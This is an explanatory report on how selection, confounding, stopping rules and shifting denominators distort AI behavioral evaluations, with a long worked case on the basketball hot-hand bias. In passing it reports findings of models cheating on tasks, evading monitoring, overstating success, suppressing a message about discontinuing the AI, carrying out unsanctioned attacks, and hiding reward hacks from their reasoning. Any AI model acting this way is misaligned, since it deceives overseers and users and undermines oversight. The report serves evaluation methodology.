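# How biased estimators and data selection can fake behavioral findings in AI model evaluations

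## What a behavioral evaluation measures and how selection enters

A behavioral evaluation tests what an AI model tends to do, whereas a capability evaluation tests what it can do. Evaluators put the model into a constructed situation many times and count how often some behavior occurs. The model is usually a large language model working as an agent, which means that it calls software tools, receives the results and acts again over many turns. Evaluators typically look for behaviors such as cheating on a task, interfering with a shutdown, overstating success to a user, and recovering or failing to recover from an error. AI developers, government institutes and private firms publish the results, which inform decisions about which models to deploy.

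Evaluators can find a behavior that the model does not have, even when their arithmetic is correct. They choose which situations to build, which attempts to include, how to label them and how to average the labels, and any of these choices can create a pattern in the results. Research on the "hot hand" in basketball, the idea that players shoot better after a streak of hits, contained this kind of error for about thirty years.

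### From scenarios to a rate

Groups use different names for the parts of an evaluation. In this report, a *run* is one attempt by a model at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial", and others call it a "rollout" or "sample". A *transcript* is the full record of a run, including its messages, reasoning, actions and results. A *step* is one action or subtask within a run that an evaluator can score as a success or a failure. A *judge* is a model or a person that labels transcripts, for example as cheating or not.

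A behavioral evaluation starts with a definition of the behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where an agent must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as trying to reach the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Searching the internet for a published solution counts as cheating, and so do failed attempts to cheat.

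Evaluators then build *scenarios*, the situations in which they test the behavior. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 environments that give a model an opportunity for unsanctioned behavior, which roughly means actions that humans would disapprove of. In one, the model selects workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The team randomly varied 12 features of the environments, such as whether the model is threatened with replacement, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

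Models can do much of this construction themselves. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which one agent writes the scenarios and then, during the run, simulates both the user and the software that the tested model is using. For one quirk that the team had planted in a model, the altered model and the ordinary one scored about 6 points apart on a 10-point scale with most simulators, but only 1 point apart with GPT-5 as the simulator. A rate from such a tool therefore depends on both the tested model and the simulator.

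A model can do different things across runs of the same task, so one run per task is a poor guide to its behavior. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of software repair tasks. They found that transcripts often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and that these small differences then grow into different solution strategies. Most researchers in this area still run each task only once.

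Before computing the final count, evaluators may discard runs in which the software crashed, or whole tasks that proved impossible to solve. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, contains questions about the rules for including and excluding tasks, and about optional stopping, which means ending data collection once the results look a certain way.

A judge then labels the remaining transcripts. In Bloom, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior, and the headline rate is the share of runs that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues tested candidate judges on 40 transcripts they had labeled by hand. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, which is good but leaves errors that can shift a rate. The evaluator then calculates the rate, compares it with the rate for another model or condition,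 and decides which results to publish.

### Twenty runs of an agent that cheats

Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of its runs on a fixed set of tasks, and an evaluator who does not know this runs it 20 times. The 5% is the *target quantity* (statisticians say estimand), the number the evaluator wants to know. The *estimator* is the rule that turns the observed runs into a guess at the target quantity, in this case the number of cheating runs divided by 20.

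If the runs are independent, the evaluator sees no cheating with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The probability of seeing one cheating run is 38%, of two 19%, and of three or more about 8%. The same agent can therefore easily have a measured cheating rate of 0%, 5% or 10%. This scatter is called *sampling error*. The usual measure of it is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n) for a true rate p and n runs, which is 4.9 percentage points for 20 runs and 0.49 points for 2,000.

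*Bias* is the gap between an estimator's average result over many repetitions and the target quantity. The simple proportion is unbiased in this example because its average over many sets of 20 runs is 5%, though the result from any one set may be misleading.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the data by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. The textbook method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the observed rate in place of the unknown p. This method is unreliable for samples as small as 20 runs. One cheating run in 20 gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a rate can't be negative, and no cheating runs give an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 20 clean runs prove the agent never cheats. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands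 of small evaluations with known true rates. They found the textbook intervals too narrow even at 100 questions, where the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions, or a Bayesian equivalent. For 20 runs, the Wilson interval is 0% to 16% if none involve cheating and about 1% to 24% if one does.

To claim an effect, an evaluator also needs a *no-effect hypothesis* (the null hypothesis), which describes what would be true if the effect did not exist. When the claim is that one agent cheats more than another, the no-effect hypothesis is that both cheat at the same rate. If two agents each have a 5% chance of cheating in each run, their cheating counts will differ in about 69% of comparisons with 20 runs per agent, so a difference in counts alone is very weak evidence. Under the standard test, the evaluator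 rejects the no-effect hypothesis only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in cheating rates excludes zero.

### Errors that more runs may not remove

Chance has a fairly dependable cure, which is more runs. False findings have three other sources, for which the cure is less dependable.

A formula can be wrong on average in small samples. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of runs, and the evaluator estimates the chance that two independent runs both involve cheating by squaring the observed rate. The true chance is 0.05², or 0.25%, but over many sets of 20 runs the estimate averages 0.49%, nearly double, because squaring gives much more weight to an occasional high count. A single set of 2,000 runs would make the error negligible, but averaging the estimates from a hundred separate sets of 20 would not, since every set has the same bias.

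*Selection* is any rule, deliberate or not, that decides which runs, steps or scenarios enter the calculation. Suppose the agent cheats in 5% of its runs. Half of its honest runs hit a time limit, none of its cheating runs do because cheating is quick, and the evaluator drops the runs that timed out. The expected cheating rate among the remaining runs is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or 9.5%. Collecting more runs narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias. With 20,000 runs, about 10,500 would remain, and the 95% confidence interval would stretch from roughly 9% to 10%, well above the true rate of 5%.

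*Confounding* occurs when a hidden common cause makes two things occur together although neither affects the other. Suppose half of the tasks are impossible and half are ordinary, and the agent cheats in 9% of runs on the impossible tasks and 1% on the ordinary ones, which again makes 5% overall. In 40% of runs on impossible tasks and 10% on ordinary ones, the agent also remarks that it may be in a test, but within each group the remark is unrelated to cheating. The cheating rate is then 7.4% among all transcripts with the remark and 4.2% among those without it. An evaluator who pooled the tasks would conclude that suspicion of a test goes with cheating, and a larger sample would only make the evaluator more confident. Random assignment protects against this for the features that an evaluator controls. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues set each of their 12 features independently of the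 others, so a threat of replacement did not tend to come with any particular instruction.

### Four kinds of claim

Most published findings about model behavior fall into one of four kinds, and selection tends to enter each at a different stage.

Some evaluations measure how often a behavior occurs. Selection can affect this rate through the choice of which sessions to collect and which to count in the denominator. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and of misrepresenting success in a similar share. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the coding traffic of Transluce, the organization that did the study. Developers elsewhere may give their agents different work, which could change the rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested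 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Models passed 41.5% of the time on average and passed honestly 26.1% of the time, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs. The 37.1% figure is higher because its denominator includes only successful runs.

The judge can also restrict what counts. AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds, because its automated judge may have missed some attempts.

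Some behavioral evaluations compare models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security firm Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The tracker's target quantity is an average over 25 scenarios, and a different 25 could change the gap between the two models or conceivably their order.

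Selection enters this kind of claim mainly through the choice of scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of their environments, and they revised the environments until some appeared. If they had tuned the scenarios on a single model, that model would probably have looked worse than the others because the scenarios fitted its weaknesses. To avoid this, they tried out their revisions on randomly chosen models, though they acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well this worked.

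Models are also hard to compare when evaluators collect different amounts of data on each. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts for cheating and found three cases on one benchmark for GPT-5 and one for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The number of runs per task varied between models, so these counts do not show that GPT-5 cheated at three times the rate of o3. CAISI warns against reading its charts as absolute claims about any model. When evaluators give both models the same questions, they can analyze the difference question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that this reduces sampling error if the same questions are hard for both models.

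**Dependence on earlier steps** means that an agent does better after a success, or worse after an error, than it otherwise would. This is plausible because an agent changes its surroundings as it works and, as Anthropic points out, its mistakes can compound. But to test it, the evaluator has to pick out steps by what came just before them. This is selection at the calculation stage, the same form that misled the basketball researchers. The rule for ending a run also affects which steps are in the data. A multi-turn run in Bloom ends when the simulator has elicited the behavior or reached the maximum number of turns, so late turns come only from runs in which the model had not yet shown the behavior. Task difficulty is a likely confounder, because steps that follow an error come disproportionately from hard tasks.

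Some evaluations measure the difference between transcripts that contain something and transcripts that don't. An evaluator might report, for example, that a model misbehaves less in runs where its written reasoning mentions a possible test. The model produced that mention rather than the evaluator assigning it to some runs, and the reasons it did so may also have affected its behavior. Selection enters before the comparison, when the evaluator decides which transcripts are fit to compare. AISI left two models out of its analysis of reasoning about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning. It found that a third, Claude Opus 4.7, rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating.

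In Järviniemi and colleagues' data, conflict between the model's goals and those of the humans is a probable confounder for this comparison. In the Claude 4.5 models, such a conflict tended to raise the odds that the model would mention being tested, by a factor of two at most. It also had a particularly large effect on how often those models took unsanctioned actions. If an evaluator pooled all the runs and split them by whether the model had mentioned a test, the group with the mention would contain a larger share of runs with a goal conflict. That group could then show more unsanctioned behavior even if suspecting a test made no difference to what the models did.

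## How the basketball hot-hand finding was reversed

Basketball players, coaches and fans widely believe in the hot hand. In 1985, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* and concluded that it was an illusion. That was the academic consensus until the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found that the estimator in the 1985 study was biased, and that correcting the bias makes the same shots look like evidence for a hot hand.

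### The 1985 experiment

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky looked at professional games, but defenders can guard a player more closely after a few hits, which makes games a poor test for a hot hand. Their main evidence came from a controlled experiment with 26 players, 14 men and 12 women, from Cornell University's teams. For each player, the experimenters found a distance from which the player would make about half of the shots. Each player then took 100 shots, except for three men who took 90, 75 and 50. The players changed position after every shot.

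The researchers calculated each player's hit rate on shots right after three or more hits in a row and on shots right after three or more misses in a row. The averages were .49 after hits and .45 after misses. One woman never took a shot after three straight hits, so only 25 players had both rates. On average, those players' hit rates were 3 percentage points higher after hits than after misses. If there were no effect, the probability of a difference at least that large (the p-value) would be .49, and researchers usually count only p-values below .05 as evidence of an effect.

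The team also surveyed 100 basketball fans, who expected a player with a 50% hit rate to make 61% of shots after a hit and 42% after a miss. The shooting data showed no clear sign of such a gap, so the three psychologists called the belief a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They argued that people see streaks in random sequences, so no amount of watching basketball would correct the belief. The study became standard evidence in behavioral economics that people misread randomness.

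Their test assumed, plausibly but wrongly, that the expected difference between the two hit rates is zero, rather than negative, when a player's chance of a hit never changes.

### Three flips of a coin

In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) use a fair coin to explain the problem. Someone flips the coin three times and writes down the result of each flip that follows a head. There are eight equally likely sequences.

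| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | none |
| TTH | 0 | 0 | none |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 8 | 4 | average 5/12 |

In HTH, for example, only the second flip follows a head, and it is a tail, so the proportion is 0. TTT and TTH contain no flip that follows a head, so they have no proportion to average. The average over the other six sequences is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair.

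The shortfall comes from averaging the sequences' proportions with equal weight, however many flips each sequence contributes. The two heads recorded in HHH together count no more than the single tail recorded in HTT. Heads are more common in the sequences that contribute two flips, so this average gives heads too little weight. Pooling the flips gives the right answer, because four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads.

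A researcher with only one sequence has nothing to pool it with, and the expected proportion is 5/12. Averaging the proportions from more sequences would not remove the bias, but the bias in a pooled proportion shrinks toward zero as the number of sequences grows.

Pooling can also mislead when the sequences come from different sources. Suppose one shooter always has a 30% chance of a hit and another always has a 70% chance, and both take the same large number of shots. In the pooled data, the hit rate is 67% after three hits and 33% after three misses, although neither player has a hot hand. The gap appears because the better shooter takes 93% of the shots that follow three hits. Comparing each player with their own record removes this error but brings back the bias from the coin example, so an analyst of streaks has to deal with both.

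### Why the average falls short

Miller and Sanjurjo proved that the shortfall is general. Their result covers any sequence of *n* ≥ 3 independent attempts, each with the same chance of success *p*, and any streak length *k* from 1 to *n* − 2. Among sequences with at least one attempt that follows *k* straight successes, the expected proportion of successes on those attempts is strictly less than *p*. They call this *streak selection bias*.

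In the proof, an attempt is eligible if it comes right after *k* successes. Suppose we pick one eligible attempt at random from a finished sequence. The chance that it is a success equals the expected proportion of successes among eligible attempts, so we need to show that this chance is below *p*.

Suppose the draw lands on attempt *t*. If attempt *t* was a failure, it ended the streak, and none of the next *k* attempts can be eligible. If it was a success, the next attempt is also eligible, and the ones after that may be. A failure therefore leaves fewer other eligible attempts, on average, and is more likely to be picked. By Bayes' rule, an attempt is then more likely to be a failure if the draw has landed on it. The last attempt in the sequence is an exception. Its outcome cannot change the number of eligible attempts because none follow it, so its chance of success stays at *p*.

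Suppose a coin is flipped three times, and one flip is drawn at random from those that follow a head. If the first flip is a head and the second is a tail, only the second can be drawn. If the first two are both heads, the third can be drawn as well, so the second is drawn only half the time. A drawn second flip is therefore half as likely to be a head as a tail, which gives a probability of 1/3. A drawn third flip is a head with probability 1/2. The draw is equally likely to land on either flip, so the overall probability of a head is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, or 5/12.

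The coin flips are still independent. Anyone who decides beforehand to look at the second flip whenever the first is heads will see heads half the time. The bias arises because the researcher searches a finished sequence for streaks, and the results determine how many flips the researcher finds.

Miller and Sanjurjo attribute the bias to two causes. First, a finite sequence contains a limited number of successes, and a streak of *k* uses up *k* of them. If a sequence has 50 heads in 100 flips, removing three heads leaves 47 in 97, or 48.5%. This explains the whole bias for streaks of one. Second, longer streaks can overlap, as when four heads in a row contain two streaks of three. Overlap concentrates the flips that follow a streak in a few sequences with long runs of heads, and averaging over sequences gives those runs too little weight. Together, the two causes lower the expected proportion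 of heads after three heads in a row to about 46% for 100 fair flips.

### How large the bias is

For streaks of one, the expected proportion of successes is

[*p* − (1 − (1−*p*)ⁿ)/*n*] / [1 − (1−*p*)ⁿ⁻¹] × *n*/(*n*−1).

With *n* = 3 and *p* = .5, the first bracket is .5 − .875/3, or .2083, the second is .75, and the last factor is 1.5. The result is .4167, which is 5/12 again. Janisch (2024), in *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic*, derives an equivalent formula that is easier to read:

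*p*/[1 − (1−*p*)ⁿ⁻¹] − (1−*p*)/(*n*−1).

Unless the sequence is very short or successes are rare, the first term is almost exactly *p*, so the bias is about (1−*p*)/(*n*−1). For 100 fair flips, the bias is only about half a percentage point.

Longer streaks have no such simple formula, and the bias grows quickly with their length. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, simulated 100,000 sequences of 100 fair coin flips, each equivalent to 100 shots by a player who always has a 50% chance of a hit.

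| Streak length | Hit rate after a streak of hits, relative to overall hit rate | Hit rate after hits minus hit rate after misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 points | −1.0 points |
| 2 | −1.6 points | −3.2 points |
| 3 | −4.1 points | −8.0 points |
| 4 | −9.0 points | −17.7 points |

Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that the expected hit rate for such a player after five hits is .35 instead of .50. The bias roughly doubles in the right-hand column because the effect that makes the hit rate after hits too low also makes the hit rate after misses too high.

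The bias is largest in short sequences. For streaks of one in a sequence of *n* attempts, the bias in the difference is exactly −1/(*n*−1), whatever the value of *p*. With ten attempts, that is about −11 percentage points. This matters for tests of whether an AI agent's success carries over from one step to the next. A researcher can avoid the bias by continuing until a fixed number of attempts have followed a streak, instead of stopping after a fixed number of attempts overall.

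### The same shots, reanalyzed

A player who always has a 50% chance and takes 100 shots should, on average, have a hit rate 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players' rate was slightly higher after three hits. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated the bias for each player from that player's hit rate and number of shots, then subtracted it. This raised the average difference from +3 points to +13, with a standard error of 4.7 and a p-value below .01. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points more accurate than the median one.

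The corrected difference was positive for 19 of the 25 players. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, 19 or more positive ones would occur less than 1% of the time. With streaks of two, the corrected average was +5.4 points (standard error 3). With streaks of four, it was +10 (standard error 6.9), just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Pooling the shots of all players leaves very little streak selection bias and gave an estimate of +17 points, which is probably too high because the players differed in skill. Adjusting for those differences, and correcting the bias that the adjustment brings back, lowered the estimate to +13.9 points, with a standard error of 5.8. The pooled estimate describes the average shot, while the estimate averaged across players describes the average player, but the two are close here.

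The correction matters even more for a replication that Avugos and colleagues published in 2013, in which Olympic players took only 40 shots each. On average, they hit about .52 after three hits and .54 after three misses. Before correction, this difference of −2 points looks like mild evidence against a hot hand. But the expected difference for a 50% shooter with no hot hand is −20 points over 40 shots, so the corrected estimate is about +18 points. Avugos and colleagues declined to share the raw data, so Miller and Sanjurjo had to work from the published averages, and their estimate has no standard error.

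The corrected difference was +8 percentage points across 33 players in the NBA's annual three-point contest. It was +7 and +4 in two smaller groups whose players each took many more shots.

Miller and Sanjurjo regard all these estimates as conservative. If a player moves in and out of a hot state, three hits in a row are only a rough sign of it. Some shots after three hits are taken in the player's ordinary state, and the comparison leaves out some shots taken in the hot state. As a result, the measured difference is smaller than the real change in the player's accuracy.

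### The permutation test

Correcting the bias with a formula requires an estimate of each player's true hit rate, but a permutation test does not. The method goes back to an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) opens with this example. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone guessing would have a 1/70 chance of getting them all right.

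For a hot hand, the test goes as follows:

1. Calculate the statistic from the player's real sequence of shots, for example the hit rate after three hits minus the hit rate after three misses.
2. Shuffle the order of the shots, keeping the same number of hits and misses, and calculate the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle for every possible order or, since 50 hits in 100 shots have more than 10²⁹ orders, for a large random sample of them.
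4. Count how many of these orders, including the real one, give a statistic at least as large as the real one. Their share of the total is the p-value.

Step 2 relies on the no-effect hypothesis, under which a player's chance of a hit is constant and the shots are independent. Every order of the same hits and misses is then equally likely, so the real order should look like a typical shuffle. If the real statistic exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

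Suppose a player takes six shots and makes only the first three. Three of the shots follow a hit, and two of those are hits, a rate of 67%, compared with 50% overall. There are 20 ways to order three hits and three misses, and the average hit rate after a hit across all 20 is 40% rather than 50% because of streak selection bias. Four of the 20 orders give a rate of 67% or more, so the p-value is 4/20, or .20. The researcher doesn't need to know the size of the bias, because it affects the shuffled sequences in the same way as the real one.

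When researchers use a random sample of shuffles, they still count the real order as one member of the set. If 120 of 9,999 shuffles match or exceed the real statistic, the p-value is 121/10,000, or .0121. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that counting the real order keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level, even though the researcher has tried only a tiny share of the possible orders.

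To test a group, the researcher shuffles each player's shots separately, averages the statistic over players, and compares the real average with the shuffled averages. Shots never move between players, so differences in skill cannot create an effect. When Miller and Sanjurjo did this with the Cornell data, the p-value for the average was again below .01.

Ritzwoller and Romano recommend the permutation test as the default for this problem. They proved that any test whose false-alarm rate is exactly 5% for every possible hit rate must be a permutation test. A test that ignores the bias and compares the three-hit difference with zero raises a false alarm in only 2% of sequences of 100 fair flips, but it also misses more of the real effects.

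The test's no-effect hypothesis assumes that a player's chance of success stays constant. A player who gradually warms up or tires can therefore also produce a low p-value, even if no shot affects the next. A low p-value is evidence that the order of hits and misses was not random, but it does not show why.

### One unusual shooter and too few shots

Ritzwoller and Romano accept the bias, but they think the Cornell data support much less than Miller and Sanjurjo's average suggests. They ran permutation tests on each of the 26 players and corrected for the number of tests, since some players will look streaky by luck. Only one player, Shooter 109, consistently stood out. He missed his first nine shots and soon afterwards made 16 out of 17. He then missed 15 out of 18 before making 16 in a row. After correcting for the bias, his hit rate was 56 percentage points higher after three hits than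 after three misses.

They then tested all the players together, using the same difference for streaks of one to four. The p-values were .146, .040, .004 and .072, so the strength of the evidence depends a good deal on the choice of streak length. Without Shooter 109, only the result for streaks of three remained significant at the 5% level.

Miller and Sanjurjo based their main estimate on the comparison that gave this surviving result. They had a reason to prefer it, since earlier research found that people typically perceive a streak from the third event on. Leaving out Shooter 109, who had a 56-point difference, lowers the average in their table only from about +13 to about +11, so he doesn't account for most of the estimated effect. However, much of the confidence that the effect is real depends on him, because the other players' results are too noisy to establish it firmly.

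Ritzwoller and Romano also object that the experiments were too small. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. As a realistic but generous case, they suppose that half of all players become 3.8 percentage points more accurate after three hits and 3.8 points less accurate after three misses, while the other half never change. That is half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of NBA shooting accuracy. None of the four controlled experiments they examined had adequate power to detect such an effect.

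Their approximation gives the Cornell experiment, with its 2,515 shots, about a 24% chance of detecting such an effect. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 17,000 shots. The original failure to find a hot hand was therefore weak evidence against one, even apart from the bias.

Low power is also a reason to doubt the size of the corrected estimate. In Ritzwoller and Romano's case, the average difference across all players would be 3.8 points. With a standard error of 4.7, an estimate has to exceed about 9 points to be significant in a two-sided test, so any estimate that did would be more than twice the true effect. Miller and Sanjurjo argue that three hits are only a rough sign of a hot state, which would instead make the estimate too low. The Cornell data are too few to show which bias is larger. There is decent evidence of some streakiness, but the estimate of +13 points is a very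 uncertain measure of it.

### Whether people still overestimate streaks

Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, separates two claims in the 1985 study. The first is that the hot hand is essentially zero, and the second is that people think it is bigger than it is. He accepts that Miller and Sanjurjo overturned the first, but he thinks the second still holds and is more important for psychology.

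Part of Simonsohn's evidence concerns free throws, the unguarded shots that players often take in pairs after a foul. Fans in the 1985 survey expected a player who makes 70% of free throws to make 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss, a difference of 8 percentage points. Simonsohn puts the real difference at 0 to 2 percentage points, based on later studies with much more data. Streak selection bias cannot explain the gap, because a pair contains only one shot that follows another.

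Simonsohn also used bets the Cornell players placed on their own shots. Making a shot had a correlation of .40 with betting on the next one, but only .05 with making the next one. The bias largely cancels in this comparison because both figures concern the same shots. To judge what a correlation of .40 would imply, he simulated a player who shoots like the least accurate player in the NBA after a miss, improves with each hit, and shoots like the most accurate after three hits in a row. Even for this implausibly streaky player, the correlation between one shot and the next was only .17.

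Miller and Sanjurjo reply that the bets reveal little about what the players believed. Someone who thinks the chance of a hit has risen from 49.9% to 50.1% may switch from betting on a miss to betting on a hit, so a tiny change in belief could produce a large correlation. Simonsohn answers that people don't usually bet this way, and that the correlation was strong even for players whose hit rates were far from 50%. Miller and Sanjurjo also object to Simonsohn's account of the history. In the 1985 paper and much of the work that followed, they say, overestimating the hot hand meant seeing something that does not exist at all.

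Ritzwoller and Romano also doubt the evidence on beliefs. The survey questions were about an imaginary player, and their wording may have implied that streaks are real. They propose having observers state a probability before each shot and paying them for accuracy, which would measure belief in the same units as the shooting data. I still think the free-throw comparison is the best evidence available, if the survey answers are at least roughly right.

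### Whether a hot hand survives a change of position

In the NBA's three-point contest, players normally take five shots from each of five positions around the basket. *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest* (Lantis and Nesson, 2021) analyzed 9,160 of these shots from the contests between 1986 and 2019. It pooled the shots, which keeps streak selection bias small, and controlled for skill using each player's hit rate on other shots in the same year's contest.

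Players were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to make a shot if they had made the previous one. The whole effect came from consecutive shots at the same position, where a hit raised the chance of another by 5 to 9.5 points, depending on which of the five shots it was. On the first shot after a move, players who had made the previous shot were 2 points less likely to score, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even three straight hits made no difference once the player had moved.

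Lantis and Nesson infer that a hot hand probably doesn't exist in ordinary play, where players rarely take consecutive shots from the same place. This goes somewhat beyond their data, because the contest includes only about 1,500 first shots after a move. By a rough calculation, that gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so they could have missed a small effect. Miller and Sanjurjo, who collected the contest data, did find an effect on those first shots. Lantis and Nesson attribute part of the disagreement to the opening three shots of each round, which Miller and Sanjurjo counted as not following a streak. Players shoot worse early in a round, so this choice makes later shots look better by comparison.

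The contest results also fit poorly with the reanalysis of the 1985 experiment. The Cornell players changed position after every shot, so if moving destroys a hot hand, the reanalysis should have found little sign of one. Either small moves along an arc disrupt a hot hand less than moves between the contest's positions, or chance contributed more to the corrected Cornell estimate than its p-value suggests.

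### What was reversed and what was not

None of these critics disputes the theorem or the need for a correction. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky inferred from a difference of +3 points that their players' shots behaved like coin flips, but coin flips would have averaged a difference of about −8 points. Their inference was wrong, and the Cornell data now count as evidence for a hot hand in at least one player and probably in more.

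The correction did not establish how large or common the hot hand is, whether it occurs in games, or whether fans and players judge streaks accurately. They may well be right that the hot hand exists and still greatly overestimate its effect.

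## Fixing the quantity, the denominator and the number of runs

The basketball researchers fixed the number of shots in advance, but the hits and misses decided how many of those shots followed a streak. The denominator therefore depended on the results. Evaluators of AI models let in the same kind of error when they settle what to count after seeing some of the data. They can prevent much of it by writing down five decisions before anyone reads a transcript. For the agent that cheats in 5% of its runs, the record might look like this:

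| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | The chance that this agent, at its default settings, cheats in one run, averaged over tasks like these |
| Unit | One run |
| Denominator | Every run that started, whether or not the agent passed |
| Weights | Each task counts equally |
| Stopping rule | 10 runs on each of 50 tasks, then stop |

The same transcripts could yield very different cheating rates depending on the unit counted. Suppose each run has 20 steps, and the agent cheats in 25 of the 500 runs, in one step each, all on 5 of the 50 tasks. It then cheats in 0.25% of steps, 5% of runs and 10% of tasks. An evaluator who chooses the unit after the runs can change the headline rate by up to a factor of 40.

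The weights matter when some tasks have more runs than others. Suppose the evaluator gets suspicious and gives those 5 tasks 30 runs each, and the agent still cheats in half of them. The pooled rate rises to 75 in 600, or 12.5%, while the average that weights each task equally stays at 5%.

The target quantity should also specify the model's settings. *Temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and some evaluators set it to zero to make results repeatable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against this because it can change the rate being measured. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, the model scores 67% on average at its normal temperature but 75% at zero, where it always gives its likelier answer. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%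 of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Even at zero, the results weren't repeatable, because rounding varies with how the software running the model groups and parallelizes the work.

### Stopping when the behavior appears

An evaluator might run the agent until it first cheats and then report one case divided by the number of runs. For a true rate *p*, this estimate averages −*p* ln *p*/(1−*p*). With *p* = .05 that is 15.8%, more than three times the true rate. If the evaluator instead gives up after 20 runs without cheating and reports 0%, the average only falls to 14.7%. One time in twenty, the agent cheats in its first run and the evaluator reports 100%, which alone adds 5 percentage points to the average.

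The simple proportion is unbiased if the evaluator fixes the number of runs beforehand. For a very rare behavior, the evaluator can instead fix the number of cases to observe, *r*, at two or more and stop when the *r*th case occurs. If that happens on run *N*, the unbiased estimate is (*r*−1)/(*N*−1). For example, if *r* is 3 and the third case occurs on run 41, the unbiased estimate is 2/40, or 5%, whereas the simple proportion is 3/41, or 7.3%.

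Stopping rules also affect comparisons. Suppose two models behave identically, and an evaluator collects data in up to five equal batches, tests for a difference after each one and stops at the first p-value below .05. The chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%. Requiring a p-value below about .016 at every test brings it back to 5%, but only if the evaluator set the limit of five tests in advance.

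### A share with a moving denominator

A share can rise because its numerator grew or because the rest of its denominator shrank. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Google looked at a small training run, separate from its production models, in which training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of reward hacks that were silent, meaning that the model did not mention them in its reasoning, rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

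The first figure may look like a 61% fall in openly discussed hacks. Of every 100 hacks at the start, 88.8 were open and 11.2 silent. A 61% fall would leave 34.6 open hacks, raising the silent share to 24% even if the number of silent hacks had not changed. On this reading, the shrinking denominator would account for about half of the rise to 36.4%.

However, the 61% describes vocabulary, and a model that mentions a shortcut once instead of five times still discusses it openly. The passage also reports a change in the opposite direction, a 26% increase in features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking. The table shows what a final silent share of 36.4% would mean under three assumptions, starting from 100 hacks and keeping the number of runs the same.

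| Assumption | All hacks at the end | Open | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hacks fell by 61% | 54 | 35 | 20 |
| Total did not change | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| Total rose by 26% | 126 | 80 | 46 |

Silent hacks became more frequent in all three cases, so Google's qualitative conclusion holds. But the increase could be anywhere from 1.8-fold to 4.1-fold. The last row fits the published figures best, although solution features are only a proxy for hacks. In that row, open hacks fell by just 10%, and most of the change was new silent hacking.

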